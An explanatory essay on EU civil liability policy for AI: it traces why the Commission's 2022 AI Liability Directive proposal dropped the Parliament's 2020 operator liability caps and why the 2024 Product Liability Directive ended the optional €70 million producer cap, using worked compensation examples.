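# Why the EU's 2022 AI liability proposals left out the Parliament's liability caps

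## What the Parliament asked for in 2020, and why it wanted caps

Civil liability law determines who pays when one person's activity injures another or damages their property. In the European Union (EU), most of it is national law. The main exception is product liability, which EU legislation has governed since 1985. The EU had been considering whether artificial intelligence (AI) needed its own liability rules since at least February 2017, when the European Parliament, the EU's elected chamber, passed a first resolution on civil law rules for robotics. In October 2020 the Parliament went further and sent the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, a draft law. Under it, anyone running a high-risk AI system would pay for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, up to a fixed cap. The Commission's two proposals of September 2022 included neither this liability nor the cap.

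### Three kinds of liability and one accident

Suppose a parcel company's self-driving delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her hip.

Under fault-based liability, the usual rule in most European countries, she has to prove that the company acted carelessly or on purpose, that she suffered damage, and that the company's conduct caused the damage. She might show that staff ignored a warning about a failing sensor, for example, but she gets no compensation if the staff did everything right.

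Under strict liability, the company pays even if it wasn't careless, because it controls the risk that led to the harm. She only has to show that the robot hurt her. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written mostly in spring 2021, gives aircraft, railways, ships and motor vehicles as the standard cases. Lawmakers use strict liability where serious or frequent harm can happen even when nobody is at fault, or where fault is so hard to prove that many victims would go without compensation.

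In a product liability claim, the pedestrian sues the robot's producer instead. She doesn't have to prove carelessness here either, but she must prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury.

AI makes fault and defect harder to prove. Gerhard Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that autonomous systems make decisions their software does not fully determine. Wendehorst points out that when the code is opaque, a victim will struggle to trace the harm to anyone's negligence or to a feature a court would call a defect. Strict liability avoids both problems, which is why it came up so early in the debate.

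A liability cap is the most that a liable party can be made to pay, however large the loss. It limits how much the winner of a case collects but doesn't affect who wins. A broken hip rarely costs millions, so a cap of €2 million would make no difference to this pedestrian. It would matter to a young person who needs care for life, or to the victims of a crash that hurts a dozen people. They would bear any loss above the cap themselves unless someone else compensated them.

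### The line of events

An expert group set up by the Commission reported on liability for new technologies in November 2019. The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020. The first draft of the Parliament's text followed in May and the final resolution in October. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which covers the safety of AI systems but not compensation. On 28 September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, accompanied by its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), and a new Product Liability Directive. The EU adopted the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the latter applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

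### The resolution of 20 October 2020

The European Parliament made its request in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached. According to the Parliament's own summary, 626 members voted for it, 25 voted against and 40 abstained. The resolution was not binding. The EU treaties let the Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons.

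The draft regulation makes the operator liable, meaning whoever controls the risk of running the system. This includes the "frontend" operator, who uses the system and benefits from it, like the parcel company. It also includes the "backend" operator, who continuously supplies the system's features, data and support, as a software firm might, unless product liability law already covers that firm. Wendehorst had developed this distinction for the 2019 expert report.

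The Parliament defined a high-risk AI system as a listed autonomous system with significant potential to cause harm at random, but it left the list empty. The draft of May 2020 had named drones, highly automated cars, traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines that clean public places, and according to Wendehorst those entries met heavy resistance. The AI Act uses the same term, but its list is different.

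Under Article 4(1), the operator of a high-risk system is strictly liable for any harm the system causes. The operator cannot avoid liability by showing that it took every care or that the system acted on its own, but it is not liable if the harm was caused by force majeure, an outside event beyond anyone's control (Article 4(3)). For all other AI systems, the Parliament kept fault-based liability but presumed fault, so the operator has to prove due care (Article 8). It set no caps for these systems and left the amount of compensation to national law (Article 9).

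Article 5(1) caps an operator's liability at €2 million for death or for harm to health or physical integrity, and at €1 million for damage to property or for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Immaterial harm might be anxiety that costs someone earnings without amounting to a recognised illness. A cross-reference in Article 6(2) puts an injured survivor's medical costs and lost earnings under the €1 million limit instead of the €2 million one. This is probably a mistake, and it also appears in the May draft.

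Article 4(4) requires frontend operators to insure the operation of the system and backend operators to insure their services, at a level adequate to the compensation in Articles 5 and 6. An operator would buy cover up to the cap and owe nothing beyond it under the regulation.

Under Article 5(2), if several victims' combined losses exceed the cap, each victim's compensation is reduced proportionally. Suppose one incident injures three people, whose losses are €1.5 million, €1 million and €0.5 million. Their losses total €3 million and the cap for injuries is €2 million, so each receives two thirds of their loss, which is €1 million, about €667,000 and about €333,000 respectively. The remaining €1 million stays unpaid, even though each person's loss was below the cap and would have been fully compensated if that person had been the only one injured.

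### From ten million to two

The caps had been much higher in the draft of May 2020, five months earlier. Its author was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat and the Parliament's rapporteur, the member in charge of the file. His draft, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), proposed caps of €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property. Under those caps, the three victims would have been compensated in full.

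Neither Voss's explanatory statement nor the adopted resolution explains why the Parliament lowered the caps. Some committee members had pressed for no cap at all. Parltrack, a website that records the work of members of the Parliament, lists amendments by the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky that would have deleted both caps and the proportional cut and left the calculation of damages to national rules. In Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)*, the German Social Democrat's amendments say that operators "shall fully compensate" any harm and leave the cap provisions blank, apparently to delete them.

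A change of wording may partly explain the lower caps. Voss's caps were total amounts for "one or several persons" harmed by the same operation, while the adopted Article 5(1) refers to harm to "an affected person". Recital 16 (the recitals are the numbered reasons before the articles) also mentions the harm of "a single person", where Voss's draft mentioned only a single operation. The Parliament seems to have moved from a cap per incident to a cap per victim, which can reasonably be smaller. But it kept Article 5(2) as Voss had drafted it, including a reference to "maximum total amounts" that paragraph 1 no longer contains. If the members did mean €2 million for each victim, Article 5(2) contradicts that by limiting the combined compensation for everyone harmed by the same operation.

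This is only one possible inference from the drafting. Between May and October the Parliament also extended the regulation to backend operators and immaterial harm, and it may have accepted lower caps in exchange.

Voss's draft cites no source for its own caps of €10 million and €2 million, but they match the German limits for accidents caused by automated driving. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a car strictly liable, and section 12 caps that liability at €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property. Since 2017 both limits have been twice as high where an automated driving function caused the damage. Like Voss's draft, the Act reduces each victim's compensation proportionally when several victims' claims together exceed the cap. Voss's explanatory statement also compares the person who deploys a high-risk AI system with the owner of a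 car or a pet.

| Rule | Death or injury | Property | Paid to the three victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of May 2020 | €10 million | €2 million | €3 million |
| Resolution of October 2020 | €2 million | €1 million | €2 million |
| German Road Traffic Act, ordinary driving | €5 million | €1 million | €3 million |
| German Road Traffic Act, automated driving | €10 million | €2 million | €3 million |

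German lawmakers raised their cap for automated driving, and the Parliament's cap was a fifth of that higher figure. The Parliament's cap also compares badly with the EU's own rules on motor insurance, which the Parliament named as the model for its insurance duty. The Motor Insurance Directive of 2009 required cover for personal injury of at least €1 million per victim or €5 million per claim. Those are minimums for insurance, not limits on liability, but one might have expected a regulation built on that model to set caps at least as high.

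Under Article 4(5), the regulation would have prevailed over national law where the two classified an AI system differently for strict liability. If the Commission had put self-driving cars on the list, as Voss had wanted, the limit on compensation for someone hurt by one in Germany might have fallen from €10 million to €2 million. Lagodinsky had proposed that the regulation prevail only where it was better for victims, but the Parliament did not adopt this.

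It is also hard to reconcile with one of the resolution's stated principles, that people should have the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm. Wendehorst's chapter does not discuss the caps, but it makes a related point about strict liability: a person run over by a vehicle hardly cares whether AI was driving. If a type of machine is dangerous enough for strict liability, the rule should cover human-driven versions too.

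### Claims outside the cap

A cap on one kind of claim harms victims less if they can also bring another kind. In Germany, the limits apply to strict liability under the Road Traffic Act, but section 16 preserves wider liability under other federal law. An accident victim who can prove negligence may therefore sue under the Civil Code for the whole loss.

The Parliament's text is less clear. Article 2(3) preserves additional claims against the operator under contracts and under the rules on product liability, consumer protection, anti-discrimination, labour and environmental protection. Voss had preserved only contractual claims; the longer list follows Lagodinsky's amendment on Parltrack. The list does not include ordinary fault claims. Whether fault claims survive decides whether the three victims can recover the missing €1 million, because they have no contract with the operator and a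 product liability claim would need a defect.

There are arguments both ways. Article 4(5) overrides national law only on how systems are classified for strict liability, which suggests that national fault law still applies alongside the regulation. But the Parliament asked for full harmonisation, meaning rules that member states may neither tighten nor loosen, and the list of six sources of additional claims suggests that any other source is excluded. Recital 22 also recommends special compensation funds for losses far above the caps, which makes most sense if the operator owes nothing above the caps.

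Diane Galbois-Lehalle's early commentary on the resolution, *AI and Civil Liability* (2021), lists product liability, contract and consumer protection among the claims that survive but does not mention fault. An added phrase in Article 2(3) would have settled whether fault claims survive too. One of the commentary's objections, discussed below, is fully convincing only if fault claims are barred or too hard to prove.

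### The Parliament's reasons, and how they hold up

The Parliament gave two direct reasons for setting limits. In paragraph 19 of the resolution, it argued that the new strict liability law should fix the amounts of compensation because member states' strict liability laws commonly do. In recital 16, it argued that the ceiling should be "significantly lower" than the one in product liability law because a product defect can affect a whole production line, whereas an operator is liable for a single operation of a single system. Product liability law at the time let member states set a cap of at least €70 million on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect.

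The text raises two further concerns without explicitly linking them to the caps. The first is insurance. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and for autonomous AI there were hardly any. The Parliament warned that "uncertainty regarding risks should not make insurance premiums prohibitively high". A cap helps because the insurer then knows the most that one incident can cost, which is useful when victims of physical injury have 30 years to sue under Article 7. Members seem to have grown less confident about insurance during 2020. In May, Voss had written that the market would supply any new type of insurance that operators needed. By October, the Parliament wanted someone to investigate "how and under which conditions liability is insurable". Those doubts would be consistent with lower caps, although no member gave them as the reason.

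The Parliament was also concerned about small companies and start-ups. It observed in recital 20 that liability affects whether they can raise capital, do research and bring products to market.

The insurance argument is the stronger of these, but it supports having some cap rather than this one, since insurers were already covering cars for larger sums. A cap also limits the size of a claim but not the number of claims, and the Parliament weakened its own case by adding immaterial harm. Wendehorst objects that strict liability for such harm makes the situations in which compensation is due "potentially endless" and hard to insure. In her example, recruitment software advises against hiring a candidate. If the candidate loses income as a result, the operator would owe compensation even if the advice was sound and nobody discriminated. Even with each claim capped at €1 million, an insurer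 could face claims from thousands of rejected candidates.

The €2 million cap would apply to firms of every size, so a start-up with one delivery robot would have the same limit as a multinational with a fleet of them.

The comparison with product liability suits the delivery robot, where one operation would cause one collision and usually injure one person, but it works badly for the systems that most worry people. Voss's list included autonomous traffic management, where a single failure could cause many crashes, and his explanatory statement refers to the "potentially enormous group" of people whom a system in a public space might harm. The recital justifies a low ceiling by citing the injury of one person, but Article 5(2) would make everyone injured share that one sum.

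The Parliament also promised more than the caps allow. In recital 5 it declared that victims of AI need a right to "full compensation". In recital 22 it encouraged member states to set up special funds, for a limited time, for exceptional cases in which compensation "significantly exceeds" the caps. Voss had in mind disasters on the scale of a large terrorist attack. The funds would be optional, the resolution does not specify who would pay into them, and paragraph 25 rejects a publicly funded EU scheme for filling gaps in insurance. A government might well create a fund after a catastrophe, but it seems unlikely to do so for three people who are €1 million short.

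Galbois-Lehalle criticised this contradiction in January 2021, calling the ceilings incompatible with the principle of full compensation, but also wrote that product liability had no ceiling, overlooking the €70 million option. Galbois-Lehalle's more original objection was that operators would face less liability risk from running the more dangerous systems. Article 9 leaves compensation for lower-risk AI to national law, so a victim in France or Belgium, where the law is generous, could recover more from the operator of a lower-risk system than from the operator of a high-risk one.

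Victims of high-risk systems can recover without any dispute over whether the operator took care, while the operator of a lower-risk system can escape liability by proving diligence. This benefits victims with small and middling injuries, whose losses fall below the cap. But the Parliament had already narrowed the advantage by presuming fault for lower-risk systems, and for the worst injuries the cap outweighs it. Someone with a loss of €6 million would collect at most €2 million under strict liability. Against the operator of a lower-risk system in a country without a cap, the same person would recover more on average if the chance of winning were above one in three.

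## Why the Commission proposed no capped operator liability in 2022

The Commission kept fault-based liability and tried to make it work better for victims of AI. It postponed the decision on strict liability for operators by about seven years and left the amount of compensation to national law. It explained the delay at length but mentioned the amount of compensation only in passing, so any explanation of why it left out the caps is largely inference.

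### What the proposal would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) proposed a directive, an EU law that member states carry out through national legislation. It would have given victims no new claim to compensation. They would still have sued under national fault-based liability, but with two kinds of help.

One was access to evidence (Article 3). Suppose the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot suspects that the parcel company neglected the robot's sensors, but only the company has the records. She would ask for them and, if the company refused, ask a court to order disclosure. She would need enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court would order only what was necessary and proportionate. If the company defied such an order once she had sued, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the records were meant to prove. This presumption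 would be rebuttable, meaning the company could still disprove the breach.

Disclosure applied only to systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, which already requires companies to keep records on them. In its impact assessment, the European Commission treated a highly autonomous cleaning robot as high-risk, so a delivery robot might have qualified too. The Commission accepted that autonomous drones would not qualify, although they can hurt people.

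Article 4 would also help the pedestrian prove causation. She would have to show that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of injury, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behaviour, and that this behaviour injured her. The court would then presume that the breach caused the behaviour, so she wouldn't have to explain how the software worked. If the company had sent the robot over uneven ground in poor light, against the instructions, that might be enough. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that somebody had pushed the robot.

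The presumption applied to systems that were not high-risk only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. It did not apply to high-risk systems if the company showed that the victim could reasonably get the evidence and expertise she needed.

None of this helps the pedestrian if the company took due care. The Parliament's regulation would have entitled her to compensation anyway if the robot was on its high-risk list. For other systems, it would have required the operator to prove due care. The Commission rejected that reversal of the burden of proof because it would treat victims of AI better than other victims, and because 54 of 86 business respondents had opposed shifting the burden.

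Article 5 of the proposed AI Liability Directive was the concession to the Parliament. Member states would have had two years to pass national laws. Five years after that deadline, the Commission would have reported on whether operators of certain AI systems should be strictly liable and insured, but the article did not cover caps.

### The three options

The European Commission compared three options in its impact assessment:

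- **Option 1:** easier proof.
- **Option 2:** easier proof, plus strict liability for operators of certain AI systems, with or without compulsory insurance.
- **Option 3:** easier proof now and a review of strict liability later. This became the proposal.

Option 2 was close to the Parliament's model. It would have covered people who professionally operated highly autonomous systems listed in an annex. The list might have included drones and self-driving vehicles, but probably not a stationary robot in a closed factory. Victims could have claimed directly from the operator's insurer if insurance was compulsory.

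The Commission's main objection was that it could not yet list the AI systems to be covered. Most were not on the market, and nobody knew exactly how they would work or who would control them. A vague list would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them, which would be a particular problem if they had to buy insurance before they could operate.

The European Commission also doubted that strict liability for operators was needed. Making claims easier to prove might be enough, and a more intrusive measure would then be disproportionate. Another objection was that an operator might face strict liability for using AI when a competitor doing the same job without AI did not. Insurers had repeatedly pointed out that they lacked accident data. The Commission added in the explanatory memorandum to the proposed directive that national legal traditions differed.

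Most of these are reasons to wait, but more time and data would not remove the objection about competitors without AI. That objection resembles Wendehorst's objection to strict liability rules that cover only AI.

### A gap of three points

Commission staff scored each option from −5 to +5 against doing nothing.

| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | 4 | 3 | 4 |
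| Avoiding divergent national rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal protection for victims | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence with other law | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Proportionality | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 24 |

Option 2 lost one point each on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. It still came last when staff tried other weightings, but the scores are less informative than they look. Staff counted the difficulty of describing future systems against option 2 twice, under legal certainty and under proportionality. They also wrote that strict liability could prevent gaps in compensation "even more effectively" than making proof easier, yet gave all three options a 4 for protecting victims. A 5 for option 2 would have cut the gap to two points.

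Options 1 and 3 tied because they would have changed the same rules at first. The European Commission called the choice between them political. It preferred option 3 partly because that option included both elements of the Parliament's request, although one was only up for review.

Deloitte, the consultancy the Commission had hired to study the economic effects, favoured two packages that were closer to option 2. Both combined easier proof with strict liability for operators of riskier systems and compulsory insurance. Deloitte didn't assess easier proof alone, so the Commission chose a package that its own economic consultant had not tested. Commission staff argued, plausibly, that Deloitte's findings still applied because most of the expected benefit came from clearer and more uniform rules, and few systems would have fallen under strict liability anyway.

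### Business opposition and the cost of insurance

The public consultation ran from October 2021 to January 2022, and 233 respondents answered the questions on AI. Of the 84 businesses and business associations, 59 opposed strict liability under minimum harmonisation, which would let member states protect victims more than EU rules required. Only 35 opposed it under full harmonisation, where member states could not go further. Of the 88 EU citizens, 68 supported strict liability under full harmonisation. Nearly all of the nine small and medium-sized companies that responded individually also supported strict liability.

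Anyone could respond, so these numbers don't measure opinion among businesses or the public at large. They do suggest that many companies objected less to strict liability itself than to having 27 different versions of it. The Commission had chosen minimum harmonisation for all three options, the form of strict liability that businesses disliked most.

Cost is a weaker explanation. The European Commission estimated how much each package would add to the liability insurance premiums paid in the EU each year:

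| Package | Rise in yearly premiums |
|---|---|
| Easier proof | €5.35–16.1 million |
| Easier proof and strict liability | €8.89–26.82 million |
| Easier proof, strict liability and compulsory insurance | €12.44–37.57 million |

Even the highest estimate is less than 0.1% of general liability premiums in the EU, which came to about €42 billion in 2019. The estimates are rough. They assume that premiums linked to AI would rise by 15%, 25% and 35% respectively, which implies that these premiums total between €36 million and €107 million a year. Elsewhere in the same document, staff put them at less than a third of that. But cost would be a serious objection to strict liability only if the estimates were far too low, and staff gave all three options the same score for efficiency.

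### Where the caps went

The simplest explanation for the missing caps is that the proposed directive created no compensation claim that a cap could limit. The Commission decided not to regulate contract terms that exclude or limit liability partly because its preferred option did not "introduce a harmonised claim for compensation". That reasoning applies equally to caps set by law.

This doesn't explain why option 2, which would have created strict liability, also had no EU cap. Under that option, EU law would have settled the operator's defences, such as force majeure or the victim's own fault, and left "other modalities" to each member state. A country could presumably have set its own cap or chosen not to have one.

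The European Commission came closest to stating a reason in Annex 4 of the impact assessment, which compares the options with the Parliament's resolution. It wrote that option 2 would leave out anything not strictly linked to the specific challenges of AI, such as the calculation of damages. Recital 10 of the proposed directive also leaves that calculation to national law. The reasoning makes sense for caps too, since lifelong care costs the same whether or not AI caused the injury.

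But the Commission did not explicitly apply it to caps. Annex 4 summarises the Parliament's rules on operators, high-risk systems, insurance and immaterial harm without mentioning the caps. It refers at one point to calculating damages "in specific cases (such as death)", which sounds more like the Parliament's Article 6, which covers the losses that can be compensated, than Article 5, which sets the maximum amount.

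The Commission knew the arguments about caps. In June 2020, a month after Voss published his draft, it held a series of webinars, including one on strict liability for operators. Several participants argued that caps were important because insurers would otherwise struggle to calculate cover. Medical technology companies wanted them for their own industry. Carmakers were sceptical of EU-wide caps because member states calculate damage differently, and a lawyers' association replied that different national caps would encourage victims to sue wherever they could get the most. Consumer representatives opposed caps altogether. The Commission recorded that it had considered all of this feedback and used it in designing option 2, but did not explain why it had decided against caps.

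### Reasons the Commission may have had

Minimum harmonisation probably made a uniform cap impractical. It lets member states protect victims better than EU law requires, so any of them could have kept strict liability without a cap, and an EU maximum of €2 million would have bound only the countries that wanted it. The Commission rejected full harmonisation because it expected governments to resist and because protection might have fallen in countries with broader strict liability. At a workshop in February 2022, some governments asked it not to lower the protection in their national law, which a binding cap of €2 million could have done for victims of self-driving cars in Germany.

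Minimum harmonisation doesn't explain the absence of any rule on caps, because the EU could have let member states cap operators' liability at no less than a set amount, as it had done for producers with the €70 million option.

The Commission also claimed that the Parliament had "ultimately opted for a minimum harmonisation approach". Annex 4 more precisely limits this description to the Parliament's rules for lower-risk systems, which had no caps. For high-risk systems, the Parliament wanted its regulation to prevail over national classifications.

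The principle of equal protection is a less convincing explanation. The Commission wanted victims of AI to be as well protected as other victims, and it used this principle to reject rules that would have favoured them, including special compensation for immaterial harm. A cap that applied only to AI could instead disadvantage them, depending on what else they could claim. If capped liability replaced a fault claim for the whole loss, a badly injured victim might be worse off than someone hit by a human courier. Under option 2, however, victims would have kept their fault claims alongside strict liability, so even a low cap on strict liability could not have left them worse off than they already were.

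The European Commission may have thought that insurance made caps unnecessary. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describes insurance as limiting liable companies' costs to their annual premiums. If that were right, a company would have little need for a cap, and victims could still recover their whole loss. But an insurer normally pays only up to the sum insured, and the company owes the rest. The full impact assessment acknowledges that insurers manage risk through exclusions and limits on cover. Some webinar participants had also argued that insurers would struggle to calculate cover without caps. If they were right, insurance could hardly replace caps.

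The Commission was inconsistent about how ready insurers were. When defending easier proof, it wrote that a competitive market for AI liability insurance "may safely be expected" and that the shortage of data would soon ease, but when arguing for a delay to strict liability, it stressed that the market was still developing. Both can be true, since strict liability would have exposed insurers to more claims. Still, the optimistic view weakens the case for both caps and waiting.

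### What the three victims would have received

The three people injured in the earlier example lost €3 million between them. Under the Parliament's cap they would have shared €2 million without having to prove fault. Under the Commission's proposal they could have claimed the full €3 million, but only by proving fault.

Leaving legal costs aside, the certain €2 million is worth more on average than the fault claim unless the claim has more than a two-in-three chance of success. This also holds for each victim individually, because the Parliament's rule cuts every payment by the same proportion. A victim who needs money for care might prefer the certain sum even if the claim's chance of success is higher than that.

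A fault claim is worth more than the capped payment if the chance of winning it exceeds the cap divided by the total loss. With a €2 million cap and a €10 million loss, that chance is one in five. For losses below €2 million, strict liability would always be at least as good. The Parliament's model is therefore better for victims of ordinary accidents, and the Commission's is better for victims of very large ones, provided they have a reasonable chance of proving fault and the company or its insurer can pay.

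Suppose the three victims have an even chance of proving fault:

| Rule | Average total payment |
|---|---|
| Fault claim only, as the Commission proposed | €1.5 million |
| Strict liability capped at €2 million, with no fault claim | €2 million |
| Strict liability capped at €2 million, plus a fault claim for the rest | €2.5 million |
| Strict liability without a cap, as option 2 would have allowed | €3 million |

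The Commission's proposal has no cap, but it gives these victims the least of the four, and it is the only one without strict liability. It would give them more than the capped payment only if easier proof raised their chances of winning above two in three. The Commission could not know whether easier proof would do that, because it had found no court cases involving the kind of AI that the proposal was meant for.

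## Why the new Product Liability Directive ended the €70 million option

On the day it proposed the AI Liability Directive, the Commission also proposed abolishing a liability cap unrelated to the Parliament's. This cap dated from 1985 and protected producers rather than operators, and each member state could decide whether to adopt it. The Commission did give a brief reason for abolishing it.

### How the cap worked

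Article 16 of *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) let a member state limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The limit had to be at least 70 million ECU, the accounting unit that the euro later replaced at a rate of one to one.

Suppose a producer sells thousands of delivery robots with the same braking fault, and over several years they injure 100 people, who lose €100 million in total. With a cap of €70 million, the victims would be €30 million short. A single accident would rarely reach the cap. The three people in the earlier example, who lost €3 million between them, could have recovered all of it. Property damage had no cap, but victims could not claim for damage below €500.

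Germany and Spain used the option. Section 10 of Germany's Product Liability Act caps liability at €85 million and reduces each victim's compensation proportionally if the claims exceed it, so each of the 100 victims would recover 85% of their loss. Spain's consumer protection code caps liability at about €63.1 million, converted from 10.5 billion pesetas. That is less than €70 million, possibly because the directive converted its minimum into national currencies at the July 1985 exchange rate. Portugal also introduced a cap when it implemented the directive.

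Reducing compensation proportionally is easier for one crash than for a product series. Victims of a defective product may sue at any time in the ten years after it reaches the market, so a court hearing the first claim cannot know how many others will have to share the capped amount, a problem Article 16 didn't address.

The cap also did not limit other claims. Article 13 of the 1985 directive preserved victims' rights under national contract law and fault-based liability, so a German victim who could prove that the producer had been careless could still sue for losses above the cap. The Parliament's 2020 draft was much less clear about whether victims could bring such claims.

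### Why governments allowed it in 1985

In the 1970s, the Commission wanted a compulsory cap. Its first draft limited liability for injuries to 25 million units of account, a predecessor of the ECU. The Commission argued that producers' liability without fault had to be limited, because insurers could not calculate an unlimited risk and would charge heavily to cover it. The Parliament had much the same concern about insurance in 2020.

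The member states' governments reversed this in the final directive. They made unlimited liability the rule, because most national legal traditions had no ceiling, and allowed a cap as an exception for countries whose traditions differed. The European Commission (2000) later described the cap as one of three options that the directive allowed because of these differences. The cap was the only one that helped producers. The other two helped victims by letting a country extend liability to unprocessed farm products and to defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

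The governments do not seem to have regarded the cap as permanent. Article 16(2) required the Commission to report after ten years on how national caps had affected consumers and trade, and the Council, which represents the governments, was then to decide whether to repeal the option. The option was still in the directive more than 20 years after the report was due. Article 18 provided for a review of the directive's amounts every five years, but the lowest permitted cap was also still €70 million, and inflation had considerably reduced its real value.

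It is unclear whether any court ever reduced an award because of a national cap, but it can't have happened often. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) counted 798 product liability claims in the courts of 28 countries between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year, and victims won roughly 60% of them. The count is certainly too low, because it left out first-instance judgments in France and many settlements everywhere were confidential. But a €70 million cap affects only disasters in which one defect injures many people, and so few recorded claims across all products can't have included many of those.

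### How the option disappeared

The 2018 evaluation mentioned the cap as one of several matters left to national law. When the Commission summed up the evaluation four years later, it named three shortcomings of the old directive: outdated definitions, the difficulty of proving a claim in complex cases, and excessive restrictions on claims. It gave the €500 threshold, not the cap, as an example of these restrictions.

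The European Commission also concentrated on other obstacles in its impact assessment for the new product liability rules. The largest was the difficulty of proof. Of the claims that were rejected, 53% failed because the victim could not prove the defect or its link to the damage. The assessment covered the time limits, the €500 threshold and the defence for undiscoverable defects as well.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) then prohibited the cap in Article 13 and gave the reason in recital 42. Contract terms that limit a producer's liability would undermine consumer protection, so the directive had to forbid them. "For the same reason", national law should not limit liability either, "such as by setting financial ceilings".

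The text hardly changed in the negotiations. The Council settled its position in June 2023 and reached agreement with the Parliament that December. In March 2024 the Parliament approved the result by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*. Earlier in the same five-year term, in 2020, the Parliament had asked for operator caps and used the €70 million option as its benchmark.

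Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires member states to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits or excludes a producer's liability under the directive towards the injured person. Recital 56 repeats the Commission's reason for this prohibition almost word for word, except that it refers to protecting "natural persons" instead of consumers. An annex matches the old directive's articles with their successors and lists none for the old Article 16.

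| Rule | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability for serial damage | Optional, at least €70 million | Forbidden |
| Smallest claim for property damage | €500 | No minimum |
| Software | Unclear | Covered |
| Time limit for injuries that emerge slowly | 10 years | 25 years |

### Is the reason convincing?

The comparison with contract terms is weaker than it looks, because a contract term could deprive a customer of all compensation, even for a small injury, while a €70 million cap would not affect most victims and would still give the rest part of their compensation. The proposal also does not address the argument from the 1970s that unlimited liability without fault is hard to insure.

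But that argument was much weaker by 2022. Producers in most member states had faced unlimited liability for decades. The European Commission expected the two main parts of its reform to raise producers' insurance premiums by a total of €18.7 million to €37.4 million a year. It estimated that victims would receive at most about €66 million a year in additional compensation across the EU, which is less than one producer might have had to pay for one defect under the lowest permitted cap. Yearly averages are a poor guide to the cost of a rare disaster, which is what a cap is meant to limit, but these suggest that the Commission expected few claims near the old limit.

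Another possible explanation is that the new directive fully harmonises the rules, and an optional cap would have kept them from being uniform. The same defective robot could expose its producer to unlimited liability in one country and a fixed maximum in the next.

But uniformity can't be the whole explanation, because the negotiators kept another of the 1985 options. The Commission had wanted the defence for undiscoverable defects to apply in every member state. Article 18 of the final directive instead lets countries that had abolished the defence keep their rules, and lets others abolish it for particular types of product where the public interest justifies this. The negotiators therefore kept an option that helps victims while removing one that helps producers, which fits the stated reason, protecting injured people, better than a general wish for identical rules.

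Producers evidently had other priorities and may not have fought hard for the cap. In the Commission's summary of its consultation, industry wanted to keep the €500 threshold and the ten-year limit, and most respondents opposed abolishing the defence for undiscoverable defects. The summary contains no comment on the cap from either side, though this doesn't prove that nobody defended it.

### When the old caps end

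Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the new directive, and Germany and Spain cannot keep their caps for products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products. Someone injured by a robot sold in Germany in November 2026 could still face the €85 million cap in a case begun in 2036.

Software complicates this because it changes after it is sold. Under recital 40 of the new directive, a product becomes a new product when an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. A robot sold in November 2026 and substantially modified by an update in 2028 would therefore probably come under the new rules, which have no cap.

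If a country misses the deadline for repealing its cap, producers could probably still rely on the cap, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. Victims would then have to try to recover any damages above the cap from the state.

### What this means for producers of AI

Under the new Product Liability Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the delivery robot hits the pedestrian because its navigation software is defective, she can sue the robot's manufacturer, the software company or both for her whole loss. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

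The directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as a continuous supply of traffic data, if the product's manufacturer supplies them or has agreed to their use. Under the Parliament's draft, many firms that supply these services could have been backend operators with capped liability. More of them now fall under product liability law, which has no cap.

The end of the €70 million option could matter more for software than for most other products. Copies of a program are identical, so one flawed update can reach every robot in a fleet overnight and cause the serial damage that Article 16 was written for. The article might have been harder to apply to robots that each kept learning from their own surroundings, because a court would have had to decide whether they were still "identical items with the same defect" before applying a cap.

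Small software companies got some relief. Normally a robot manufacturer that has compensated a victim can recover the money from the company that supplied the defective software. Under Article 12, the manufacturer can agree in advance to waive this right if the supplier is a small or very small enterprise. The supplier stays liable to the victim, so the agreement protects it only when the victim claims from the manufacturer. Unlike the Parliament's cap, which would have protected small firms at the expense of the people they injured, this rule puts the cost on a business that agreed to bear it.

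### The limits that remain

Uncapped liability is still limited in other ways, and for most victims these matter more than the cap ever did.

The pedestrian still has to prove a defect and its link to her injury, but the new directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The producer can rebut all these presumptions.

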